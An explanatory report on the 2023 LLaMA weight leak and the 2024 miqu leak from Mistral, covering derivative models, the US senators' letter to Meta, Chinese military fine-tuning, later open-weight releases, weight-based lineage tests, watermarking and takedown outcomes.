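The best early count comes from Gao and Gao (2023), in *On the Origin of LLMs*, who collected the names of 15,821 text-generation models on Hugging Face on 18 July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that same day, so almost none of these could have come from it. The counts include

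- 475 names with "llama",
- 238 with "vicuna",
- 190 with "alpaca",
- 393 with "gptq", a method of quantization,
- 153 with "lora",
- 52 with "delta".

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some models several times. Names also don't reliably identify derivatives, because some projects with "llama" in the name were independent imitations that contained none of Meta's weights, and derivatives such as WizardLM often left the word out. A conservative estimate is that Hugging Face had at least several hundred LLaMA derivatives within five months of the leak. One of them, a 7B version of Vicuna, was the site's fifth most downloaded text-generation model, with 1.02 million downloads, though automated systems can download the same model repeatedly.

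Later studies do not give a better total. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) classed 69 of its 1,018 models as LLaMA-1 and 223 as Llama 2, but it covered only a selection of models, and another 217 were labelled just "llama". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent model that each uploader had listed. That method works poorly for LLaMA because Meta had distributed it by emailed link, so derivatives had no official Hugging Face page to list as their parent.

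Laufer and colleagues found that as people made models from other models, the stated licenses tended to become more permissive, sometimes contradicting the terms of the original. The Apache label on the Vicuna upload fits this pattern. A person who downloads a derivative of a derivative may never see the first developer's restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

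The leak's effect on research is even harder to measure. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should be required to release small models, credits the LLaMA family with about 15,800 citations for the first paper alone and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies. But researchers can cite a paper without having the weights, and the family includes the later models that Meta released openly.

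The closest thing to a measurement is by the economist Mahyar Habibi. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared about 6,400 language model researchers with about 4,800 programmers who worked on projects unrelated to AI. The measure was each person's weekly activity on GitHub, relative to their own average before LLaMA's release. The calculation, called difference in differences, is

effect = (researchers after − researchers before) − (programmers after − programmers before)

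Subtracting the programmers' change removes anything that affected everyone on GitHub, such as holidays. Habibi estimated that the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period. The percentages make the change look larger than it was for most people, since going from one contribution a week to three is a 200% rise. One estimate was 0.8 extra contributions per person per week.

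Habibi presents this as the effect of Meta's release on 24 February, but the study cannot separate the effect of the release from that of the leak. It leaves out the first seven days after the release, when activity fell, and the torrent appeared just as those days ended, so nearly the whole "after" period also follows the leak. The comparison with programmers outside AI also could not distinguish LLaMA's effect from anything else that made language model researchers busier that spring, such as the release of GPT-4 on 14 March. Habibi still found a rise, though a smaller one, using only data from before that date, but acknowledged that cause was difficult to prove. Habibi also had no direct data on who used LLaMA.

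The effect on software is easier to trace, at least for llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues counted 7,681 accepted changes to the program between March 2023 and March 2026. By then, it supported 17 types of hardware backend and many model families besides Meta's. Popular programs for running models at home, including Ollama and LM Studio, rely on it. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

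## The senators' letter and Meta's later releases

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), which was working on AI legislation. They asked how Meta had weighed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done since the weights leaked. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to use, including most businesses.

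### What the senators argued

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers and that "regrettably, but predictably" the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days. They put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. They seem to be hinting that Meta didn't mind the leak, but the evidence for this is weak. Meta could favor open models without wanting a stranger to post LLaMA, and it had been sending takedown notices since March.

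The senators conceded that outside experts who have a model can find weaknesses and help fix them, and that the full weights allow research that is harder to do on closed systems such as GPT-4. They also worried that a few large companies could come to dominate AI. But they objected that a downloaded model "will always be available to bad actors", whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it and can change it when people abuse it.

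The senators' main charge was that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". This is hard to dispute, since Meta had invited applications from all over the world, Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the year before, and Solaiman had warned in the month of LLaMA's release that gates on downloadable models were unreliable. The senators mentioned none of this and relied mainly on how little Meta had published about risk compared with OpenAI.

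The senators overstated their criticism when they wrote that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of the release. In the ethical considerations section of LLaMA's model card, Meta warned that the model can produce harmful and false text. But those warnings cover the model's output, and the senators were asking what would happen if people Meta had not approved obtained the model.

Their evidence of harm was thinner:

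- **A begging letter.** Asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This is fair evidence that Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse, but a swindler can write such a note unaided in a few minutes.
- **ChatGPT.** People had used it for malware and phishing, even though OpenAI had kept it closed.
- **Stable Diffusion.** People had used the image generator to make pornographic fakes of real people. The senators added that such fakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.
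- **Alpaca.** The senators wrote that Stanford took its chatbot down over incorrect and troubling answers. They left out the hosting costs, which Stanford had also cited. There is also no good evidence that Stanford used a leaked copy of LLaMA.
- **Tinder.** People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations.

Only the Tinder case involved an undesirable use of the leaked model, and in the Vice headline the senators cited, people were only "trying" to improve their matches.

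### The nine questions

The senators gave Meta nine days to answer, until 15 June.

| Question | What the senators asked about |
|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessments before the release, including how many researchers Meta approved, how it vetted them and what safeguards it used |
| 2 | What Meta had done since to prevent or reduce harm, including how it tracked the model's spread and use |
| 3 | Steps during and after training to stop LLaMA from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime |
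| 4 | Changes to Meta's policies because of the spread, and lessons learned |
| 5 | Alternatives such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta |
| 6 | Rules for when a model is too capable or too large to make public |
| 7 | How Meta weighs risks before a release, and whether it would publish its documentation |
| 8 | Whether LLaMA's training data included anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp |
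| 9 | When Meta uses personal data for AI research |

In question 2a, the senators asked for documents on Meta's efforts to track LLaMA, "including any DMCA takedown notices, cease and desist letters, or similar efforts". The notices to Hugging Face and GitHub were already public, so the request for cease and desist letters, which companies usually send privately, was more interesting. A full answer could have shown whether Meta had written to Cloudflare, which stored Presser's mirror, or to the person who leaked the files. An answer to question 1a would have shown how many people Meta had given the weights to.

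The letter was a request for information, not a subpoena, so Meta had no legal duty to answer. The senators did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA or send more takedown notices. They had written that the model would always be available, so they are unlikely to have expected more notices to recover it. Questions 5 and 6 were about keeping weights on Meta's servers and deciding which models to withhold. Those decisions came before the weights were distributed, which was the only point at which Meta had real control.

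### Replies from Meta and open-source developers

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, a technology news site, but told employees at a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

It is unclear whether Meta ever answered the senators in writing, since neither side appears to have published a reply. Blumenthal brought up the letter at a hearing on 25 July without mentioning an answer, and the published record of that hearing contains none. Meta could have replied privately or briefed the senators' staff. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, testified before a different committee in September (LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*), but his testimony was not a reply to the nine questions.

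Open-source developers and researchers were more forthcoming. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not think its release posed an unacceptable risk. LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only about three times the size of EleutherAI's largest model, which anyone could already download. Manning preferred to regulate how people use models rather than who can have them.

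Manning also thought the release had made little difference to the spread of language models, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model with 40 billion weights. People would therefore have had something comparable by the summer of 2023, but this doesn't account for the three months between the two releases, when llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna appeared.

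Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, called the fear of spam a straw man because spammers had much cheaper ways of producing messages. Prakash had a commercial interest in the outcome, since he ran Together, a company that was building open models from a copy of LLaMA's training mixture. His argument is still reasonable for bulk spam, where the same message goes to millions of people, but it is less convincing for fraud aimed at one person, where writing something believable takes time.

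Others worried more about the pressure such a letter could exert. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next, which would restrict open source without any law against it. GitHub had already shown how this might work when it disabled 403 repositories after one letter from Meta's agent. However, nothing in the senators' letter suggests that they planned to approach hosts.

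William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the same subcommittee three weeks earlier that he supported a new agency to regulate AI. Falcon offered no evidence of coordination, and the senators had their own long-standing disputes with Meta.

### The hearing of July 2023

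The subcommittee returned to LLaMA on 25 July, a week after Meta released Llama 2. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses, none of them from Meta: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Near the end, Blumenthal told the witnesses that Meta had released the first version of LLaMA without giving much thought to the risks, and that it had then leaked "or it was somehow made known". He acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work on the second version more fully, but suspected that business decisions were driving the company.

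None of the witnesses described serious harm that LLaMA had already caused. Amodei thought that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and, on a narrow view, was not sure he objected to them. He was worried about models two or three years away, which he thought might help people make biological weapons. Bengio was concerned that anyone could cheaply fine-tune published weights for a task such as trolling. As an immediate remedy, he proposed to stop releasing more large models of this kind, but this would not affect LLaMA.

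Russell wanted the government to be able to order a recall when an AI system broke certain rules. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, replied that many consumers had ignored recalls of ordinary products. Recalling model weights is harder still. A carmaker can write to registered owners, but Meta had no list of the people who had downloaded the torrent, and those people had no reason to give up the files. Amodei similarly described uncontrolled releases as entirely out of the developer's hands.

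Russell also asked who should pay if someone misuses a model. He compared an open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, where a warning label would not excuse the seller. The comparison holds only if the model itself is dangerous, and Amodei did not think the open models of 2023 were. It also fits Llama 2 better than LLaMA, because Meta had not meant to give LLaMA to everyone.

### Did the predicted harms happen?

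The senators had predicted "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing". It is difficult to check whether LLaMA contributed to these, because a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with Meta. Russell told the senators that investigators needed a way to trace harmful output to the model that produced it and to that model's source. Without one, a short list of known cases is weak evidence that misuse was rare.

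### The Chinese military chatbot

One forbidden use of LLaMA is much better documented than the Tinder experiments. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from one of Meta's models. Two of the institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

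Accounts differ on which model it was. The copy of the report in the South African Daily Maverick has "Llama 2 13B" but dates its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. The Ghanaian Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and Pakistan Today printed "an earlier Llama 13B". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also links the model to Llama 2, but it describes the model as trained on a trillion tokens and cites Meta's February 2023 paper, details that belong to the first LLaMA.

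The ChatBIT researchers name their base model as LLaMA-13B in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The name has no "2" and uses the capital letters Meta used for its first family, so ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the model that leaked.

That does not prove they used a leaked copy. Meta had invited academic researchers worldwide to apply for access, and some of the team worked at a university, the Beijing Institute of Technology. They could have gotten the model from Meta, the torrent or a converted copy on Hugging Face. The use was unauthorized in any case, because Meta's license banned military purposes and a leaked copy came with no license from Meta.

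Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 dialogue records they collected online, then compared its answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B. They scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 3.21 |
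| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 1.59 |

These leads are modest. ChatBIT had been trained on military dialogue and Vicuna on general conversations, so ChatBIT had an advantage in matching the wording of the reference answers. The scores also do not measure whether an answer is true. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4", which makes the result sound more impressive. The figure seems to come from the Vicuna team's loose comparison with ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 was only the judge.

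Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau of Meta called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison was poor because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. Alpaca and Vicuna had each needed fewer than 100,000 examples.

Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorized and said the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Cheung called Meta's license terms "paper tigers" because Meta had no means of enforcing them against the Chinese military.

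Chinese defense researchers did not need a leak to get Meta's models. Cheung describes work at the state aircraft maker AVIC that used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming and raised reward scores in a simulation by 25% to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO, a state arms company, explored using Llama 2 to simulate troops. Meta had published Llama 2 almost a year before the ChatBIT paper came out, so Zhang and colleagues could have used it too. The leak may have let them start earlier, but they probably could have built a military chatbot without it.

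By June 2025, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had used models from Meta, OpenAI and others for intelligence tools, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. A Chinese military laboratory that lost access to every American model could still have used the Chinese ones.

### From Llama 2 to Muse

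Meta did not become more cautious about releasing weights after the senators' letter. The week after Zuckerberg's meeting with employees, VentureBeat reported that the company planned to make its next model available for commercial use, and Llama 2 came out on 18 July.

| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | To approved researchers, for noncommercial research |
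| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights, with many commercial uses allowed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Open weights |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights under Apache 2.0 |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

According to Pomfret and Pang, the Llama licenses still required a service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate license, and they prohibited military use, espionage and the development of weapons. As with the first LLaMA, Meta could not check whether people followed the terms once they had the files.

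Meta departed from its earlier practice with Muse Spark 1.2 by withholding the weights at launch. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta promised to publish them five days later, on the day it released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Meta also announced an independent board to help govern model releases, the sort of arrangement the senators had asked about in question 6. The larger model's weights followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, more than 12 times the largest LLaMA, but it uses only 42 billion of them at a time.

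Glimmer has 30 billion weights, about as many as the third LLaMA model, and a much looser license. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the Apache license as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 does not ban commercial or military use, and it lets anyone pass on copies as long as they keep the license and the required notices. Meta would therefore have no grounds for a takedown notice against someone who posted Glimmer as a torrent on those terms. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model worked with llama.cpp from the first day. Gerganov wrote that program in 2023 for LLaMA, which Meta was then trying to restrict to approved researchers.

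The leak may have led Meta to license Llama 2 for commercial use. Programmers began improving LLaMA for free once it was out, but its license prevented businesses from using the results. A commercial license for the next model would have let Meta benefit from that work. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Llama 2 came out less than five months after the leak.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Meta favored sharing its models before the leak, as its announcement of LLaMA showed, and that preference could explain both the first release and the later ones. In question 4 of their letter, the senators asked whether the spread of LLaMA had changed Meta's policies, and Meta gave no public answer. Meta had probably begun the fuller safety documentation for Llama 2 before the letter, since the model came out only six weeks later, a short time for such work.

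The link to the 2026 releases is even weaker. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Glimmer, criticizing American restrictions that he believed helped foreign laboratories. Patience saw the release mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that other companies control. Competition with China and access to people's computers are sufficient reasons to give a model away, whether or not an earlier one leaked.

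## The miqu leak and Mistral's different response

In January 2024, someone uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. It was an old model from Mistral, a Paris company known for models that anyone could download. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. Meta had asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA, but Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. There is no report of a takedown notice from Mistral, and the model's page was still online in November 2025.

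### From the upload to Mensch's confirmation

The history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* repository begins on 26 January, but VentureBeat, which calls the uploader "Miqu Dev", dates the files to about 28 January. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the uploader, posted a link to them that day.

The uploader's first description, *miqu 70b*, did not mention Mistral as the developer, but it gave the prompt format (the pattern of markers placed around a user's message to a chat model) as "Mistral". According to the description, the model had been trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, eight times the limit of Llama 2. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

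All three files were quantized for llama.cpp. Dividing each file's size by the model's roughly 69 billion weights gives the average space per weight.

| File | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| 4-bit | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

The averages are higher than the names suggest because the files also store scales and llama.cpp keeps some parts of a model at higher precision. Even the largest file could run on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

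Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it had first released another model, Mixtral, as a torrent. Mensch instead blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, in a post on X on 31 January that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few customers. The main training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so miqu was about four months old when it leaked.

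Mensch also wrote that Mistral had "trained and distributed" the old model "quite openly". This probably means that Mistral had shared it fairly freely with customers, though the phrase could also describe what the employee did.

### What the test scores showed

Early test results made people take the anonymous upload seriously. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest downloadable model, in most tests that users ran. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an API, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4.

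That benchmark was probably EQ-Bench, where miqu came close to GPT-4, according to VentureBeat. EQ-Bench asks a model to judge how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. *Model*, a page of automated newsletter summaries, gives miqu's score as 84.5. A high score on this one narrow test is little evidence that miqu could match GPT-4 at mathematics or programming. According to the summary, Mensch confirmed the scores, and miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium. In his post, he confirmed only that the model was Mistral's and did not mention Mistral Medium.

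Better documented scores come from 152334H, a user who converted miqu to a standard format and tested the converted copy. Hugging Face tested the same copy for its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Test | 152334H's score (examples shown) | Leaderboard's score (examples shown) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 74.0% (0) | 75.5% (5) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 70.4% (5) | 67.7% (5) |
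| HellaSwag, common sense | 86.9% (0) | 88.6% (10) |
| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 79.9% (0) | 85.3% (5) |

The scores differ by up to five points, even though the copy was identical. Giving the model worked examples before each question probably explains most of the gap on Winogrande, but the GSM8K scores differ even with the same number of examples. A lead of a point or two over another model therefore meant little when different people had tested the two models with different settings.

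These tests also measured a copy made from the 5-bit file, so Mistral's original might have scored slightly higher. When the leaderboard later switched to harder tests, this copy averaged 28.8, compared with 76.6 on the old ones.

### How to tell where a model came from

Before Mensch's post, users could judge miqu's origin only by its behavior. Its prompt format suggested Mistral, but anyone can train a model to use that format. Answers resembling those of Mistral's models were also weak evidence, because developers often train one model on another's output. One commenter on Hugging Face observed that most open models, when asked, name OpenAI as their developer.

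*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons can be unreliable. Llama 2 7B's probabilities for possible next tokens were closer to those of the first LLaMA 7B, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2.

Comparing the weights works much better. Training starts from random weights, and a layer's units can go in any order without changing what the model does. If two developers train separate models, there is no reason for the hundredth unit in one to resemble the hundredth unit in the other. But further training usually leaves each unit in its place, so a derivative model keeps its parent's ordering of units.

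Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same grid of weights from the same layer of both models, with one row for each unit.
2. Measure how similar every row in one model is to every row in the other.
3. Pair up the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order.
5. Combine the results from all the layers.

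The fourth step uses Spearman's rank correlation. For *h* units, where *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's, the formula is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units. If each unit's best partner is in the same position in the other model, every difference is zero and r = 1. If units 1 to 5 instead pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so r = 1 − 156 ÷ 120 = −0.3. With only five units, a perfect match could easily be luck, but real layers have thousands.

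The result is a p-value, the probability that the order would match at least this well if the models had started from independent random weights. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 70B and three other models of the same design.

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| Miqu | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin 70B | 0.539 |

Miqu's value is the lowest that Zhu and colleagues' software could record, while the other two are unremarkable. This confirms Mensch's account that the model came from Llama 2. The test worked even though the public copy had been quantized. It also detected a model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training.

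The test does not show that Mistral did the retraining. Checking that from the weights would require comparing miqu with Mistral's own copy or with another model descended from it. Mensch's confirmation is still the main evidence that Mistral did it, and he had little reason to claim a leaked model that was not his company's.

Someone hiding a model's ancestry could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second one, which compares two sets of signals inside each layer. Shuffling the units must reorder both sets in the same way, or the model stops working properly, so comparing the sets still reveals matching units. This test recognized a Llama 2 derivative even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, but it gave sensible results on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

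### Mistral's watermark

A developer can also plant evidence of ownership in advance. One method, usually called fingerprinting, is to train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If an anonymous chatbot gives the same answer, the developer has good reason to suspect it runs on the stolen weights. Another method is to change some weights slightly in a pattern the developer can later look for. A third is to train the model to favor certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern in its text.

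Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not describe the mark, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of it. It is unclear whether Mistral gave each customer a different mark. A shared mark would have shown that the model was Mistral's, but not who leaked it.

Mensch knew within about three days that the leaker worked for an early-access customer. Mistral could have learned this by putting a different mark in each customer's copy. It could also have asked each customer, since it had given the model to only "a few selected customers", or the employee could have confessed. Meta had a similar possible lead in the signed download link that LLaMA's leaker left in the torrent. Neither company publicly named anyone.

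Later research suggests that a simple mark may not last. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2026) reports that secret questions and answers often stop working after fine-tuning or quantization, and that someone running a stolen model can detect and filter out the odd answers. The paper proposes spreading a statistical pattern through all the model's responses on a broad subject or in one language, such as French.

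If each customer's copy is marked differently, two customers could compare their copies to look for the marks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) argues that developers need to embed many more fingerprints in each model, partly to defend against users who collude to avoid detection. With more fingerprints, a thief who finds some may miss others.

Mensch described the leaked copy as quantized and watermarked, which suggests that the watermark survived quantization or that Mistral added it afterward. It is unknown whether the watermark also survived the later conversions and merges.

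### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch responded on Hugging Face with a proposed edit to the model's page, like a pull request on GitHub, though news reports described it as a comment. The edit, titled "Might consider attribution", added the words "Leaked from" above a very large M, drawn in text characters, that was apparently Mistral's logo. The edited page survives in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*.

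The uploader accepted the edit. The repository's change history lists it under both miqudev's and Mensch's accounts, and the description grew from 491 bytes to about 8,500. In a later change, *Fix markdown compliance*, the uploader corrected the page's layout and kept the credit. Mensch's proposal had drawn 106 comments by the summer of 2024.

After the miqu leak, Mistral's CEO proposed a change to the leaker's page, and the leaker made it. During the LLaMA leak, a stranger had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's official page, but Meta never responded.

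Mensch's edit did not demand that the files be removed, and The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to take them down. The uploader was still active on 4 February, when they accepted modster's proposal, *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*. Mistral might have written to Hugging Face privately, but the files were still on the site a year later, so any such message either did not ask for removal or failed to achieve it.

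Some users wanted Hugging Face to act anyway, though their complaints did not have the force of a takedown notice. In a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, one argued that Hugging Face should remove the model out of respect for Mistral unless the uploader explained its origin. Others promised to share the model by torrent or upload it again, and one asked the staff to contact Mistral before deleting anything. On 7 February, BarraHome reported 152334H's converted copy as "Stolen from Mistral" and closed the report the same day.

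### Conversion and merged models

Miqudev's files were convenient for running the model but not for changing it, because most software for fine-tuning and merging expected ordinary 16-bit weights. A user called alpindale posted a conversion, *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, on 28 January, the day the leak became public. Zhu and colleagues report testing a copy with that name. On 30 January, 152334H posted a version that arranged the grids of weights "less wrongly".

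Converting the 5-bit file to 16 bits made it almost three times as large, about 138 gigabytes, without restoring the precision that quantization had removed. 152334H gave the converted model and the original the same request for extravagant prose about a cat girl. The answers began with the same 22 words and then diverged, as small numerical differences tend to cause.

People began building on the conversion immediately. By 31 January, the day of Mensch's post, the developers Undi and IkariDev had made *MiquMaid-v1-70B*, an experimental fine-tune. Hugging Face eventually listed 102 derivatives of 152334H's copy: 50 merges, 25 fine-tunes, 14 quantized versions and 13 adapters (small add-ons like LoRA files). This count includes only derivatives whose makers named the copy as the parent, so the true number is probably higher.

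Merging combines existing models without further training. Wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* uses only miqu, some of it twice. The original has 80 layers, and wolfram stacked three overlapping blocks:

- layers 1 to 40,
- layers 21 to 60,
- layers 41 to 80.

The result has 120 layers, including two copies of each of the middle 40. This increases the size from 69 billion weights to about 103 billion (69 × 120 ÷ 80), which is where the model's name comes from. None of the weights are newly trained, so any improvement has to come from running some layers twice. Another merge, *miquliz 120b*, alternates blocks of layers from miqu and a different 70B model.

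*Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024), from the end of February, instead blends miqu's weights with the corresponding weights of a role-play model. This usually works only if both models descend from the same parent, because their units are then in the same order. Because miqu descends from Llama 2, hobbyists had plenty of compatible models to combine it with. The shared order of units also allowed Zhu and colleagues to identify miqu's ancestor.

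152334H tried to stop the merging by adding a license called NOMERGE to the page. It let people use, change and sell the model but not combine its weights with those of other models. 152334H had not trained the model and had no evident right to license it. On Hugging Face, one user mocked the idea that someone could license a leaked model, and another asked whether calculating new weights from the old ones would count as merging. The 50 listed merges suggest that few people took the ban seriously.

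Other developers handled miqu's status differently. Wolfram joked that nobody should use the merged model because it contained leaked weights, then claimed that machine-made weights have no copyright, though the law on this is unsettled. The maker of one fine-tune gave up all rights to the changes from miqu, but not to miqu itself. The page for *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* warned that the model was suitable only for personal use because its parent had been leaked.

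The files stayed available to businesses too. Featherless AI's paid service still listed 152334H's conversion, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, in June 2026. The Hugging Face pages for wolfram's merge and miquliz were still up in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak. The latest evidence that miqudev's original page was still up is from November 2025.

By April 2025, few people were downloading miqu. Hugging Face showed 712 downloads for the original that month, down from 79,000 in mid-2024. These must be counts for a recent period, because a running total cannot fall. Automated systems may have inflated the earlier figure, but a drop of more than 99% probably reflects a real decline. Nobody had removed miqu, so the most likely reason is that better models had become available.

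### Why Mistral did not try to remove it

Mensch never publicly explained why Mistral left the files alone. He revealed that the model was old and that Mistral had built it on Llama 2, but any link between those facts and the decision is inference.

The model's age probably explains much of the difference. After describing the leak, Mensch said Mistral had made good progress since, and the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than a month later. LLaMA was only a week old when it leaked and was Meta's best language model. Miqu still had some value to Mistral, though. If the early tests were right, it was close to Mistral Medium, which Mistral was selling, and businesses could now run something similar without paying Mistral.

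Mistral also had less reason than Meta to fight the leak. Meta had promised to restrict LLaMA to approved researchers to prevent misuse, so ignoring the leak would have undermined its policy. Mistral already gave away the weights of its other models and depended on the goodwill of developers who used them. A joke about attribution pleased many of them and got the company favorable coverage. Takedown notices would have annoyed them, and several had already promised to repost the files. Mensch plausibly took this into account, but he did not say so.

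The connection to Llama 2 is a weaker explanation. A takedown notice would have drawn attention to how much of the model came from Meta, but Mensch volunteered the connection himself and does not seem to have been embarrassed by it. Llama 2's license also let developers own their modifications, as far as Meta was concerned. Mistral would have had to assert a copyright in weights, which is doubtful for any developer, but that doubt had not stopped Meta from sending notices.

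A trade secret claim would have been harder, because if Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", it would have struggled to show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It may have had a good contract claim against the customer whose employee leaked the files, depending on what that customer had agreed to. Mistral could have pursued such a claim privately, so its tolerance of the copies does not prove that it forgave the leaker.

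## What removal achieved in other cases

Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA and Mistral apparently sent none over miqu, yet copies of both models were still online about two years after they leaked. This comparison alone doesn't show that removal is useless, because the models and companies differed in too many other ways. Other developers have tried to remove files under different conditions. NovelAI, which offers an image and story generator, sent notices over a leak in 2022. Microsoft withdrew two of its models, WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice, soon after publishing them. In 2026, Anthropic got GitHub to disable thousands of repositories after the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, leaked.

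| Case | What escaped | Size | Time before the owner acted | What hosts did | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Image models and source code | 2 to 8 GB per model | About 7 weeks to the first notice in a host's log | GitHub processed a notice against 24 repositories | Copies on Hugging Face |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Four language models | 235 GB | 3 or 4 days | GitHub disabled 403 repositories; Hugging Face opened a discussion | The torrent and many copies |
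| Miqu, January 2024 | A quantized language model | 25 to 49 GB per file | About 3 days, to suggest a credit | No known removal | The original files and conversions |
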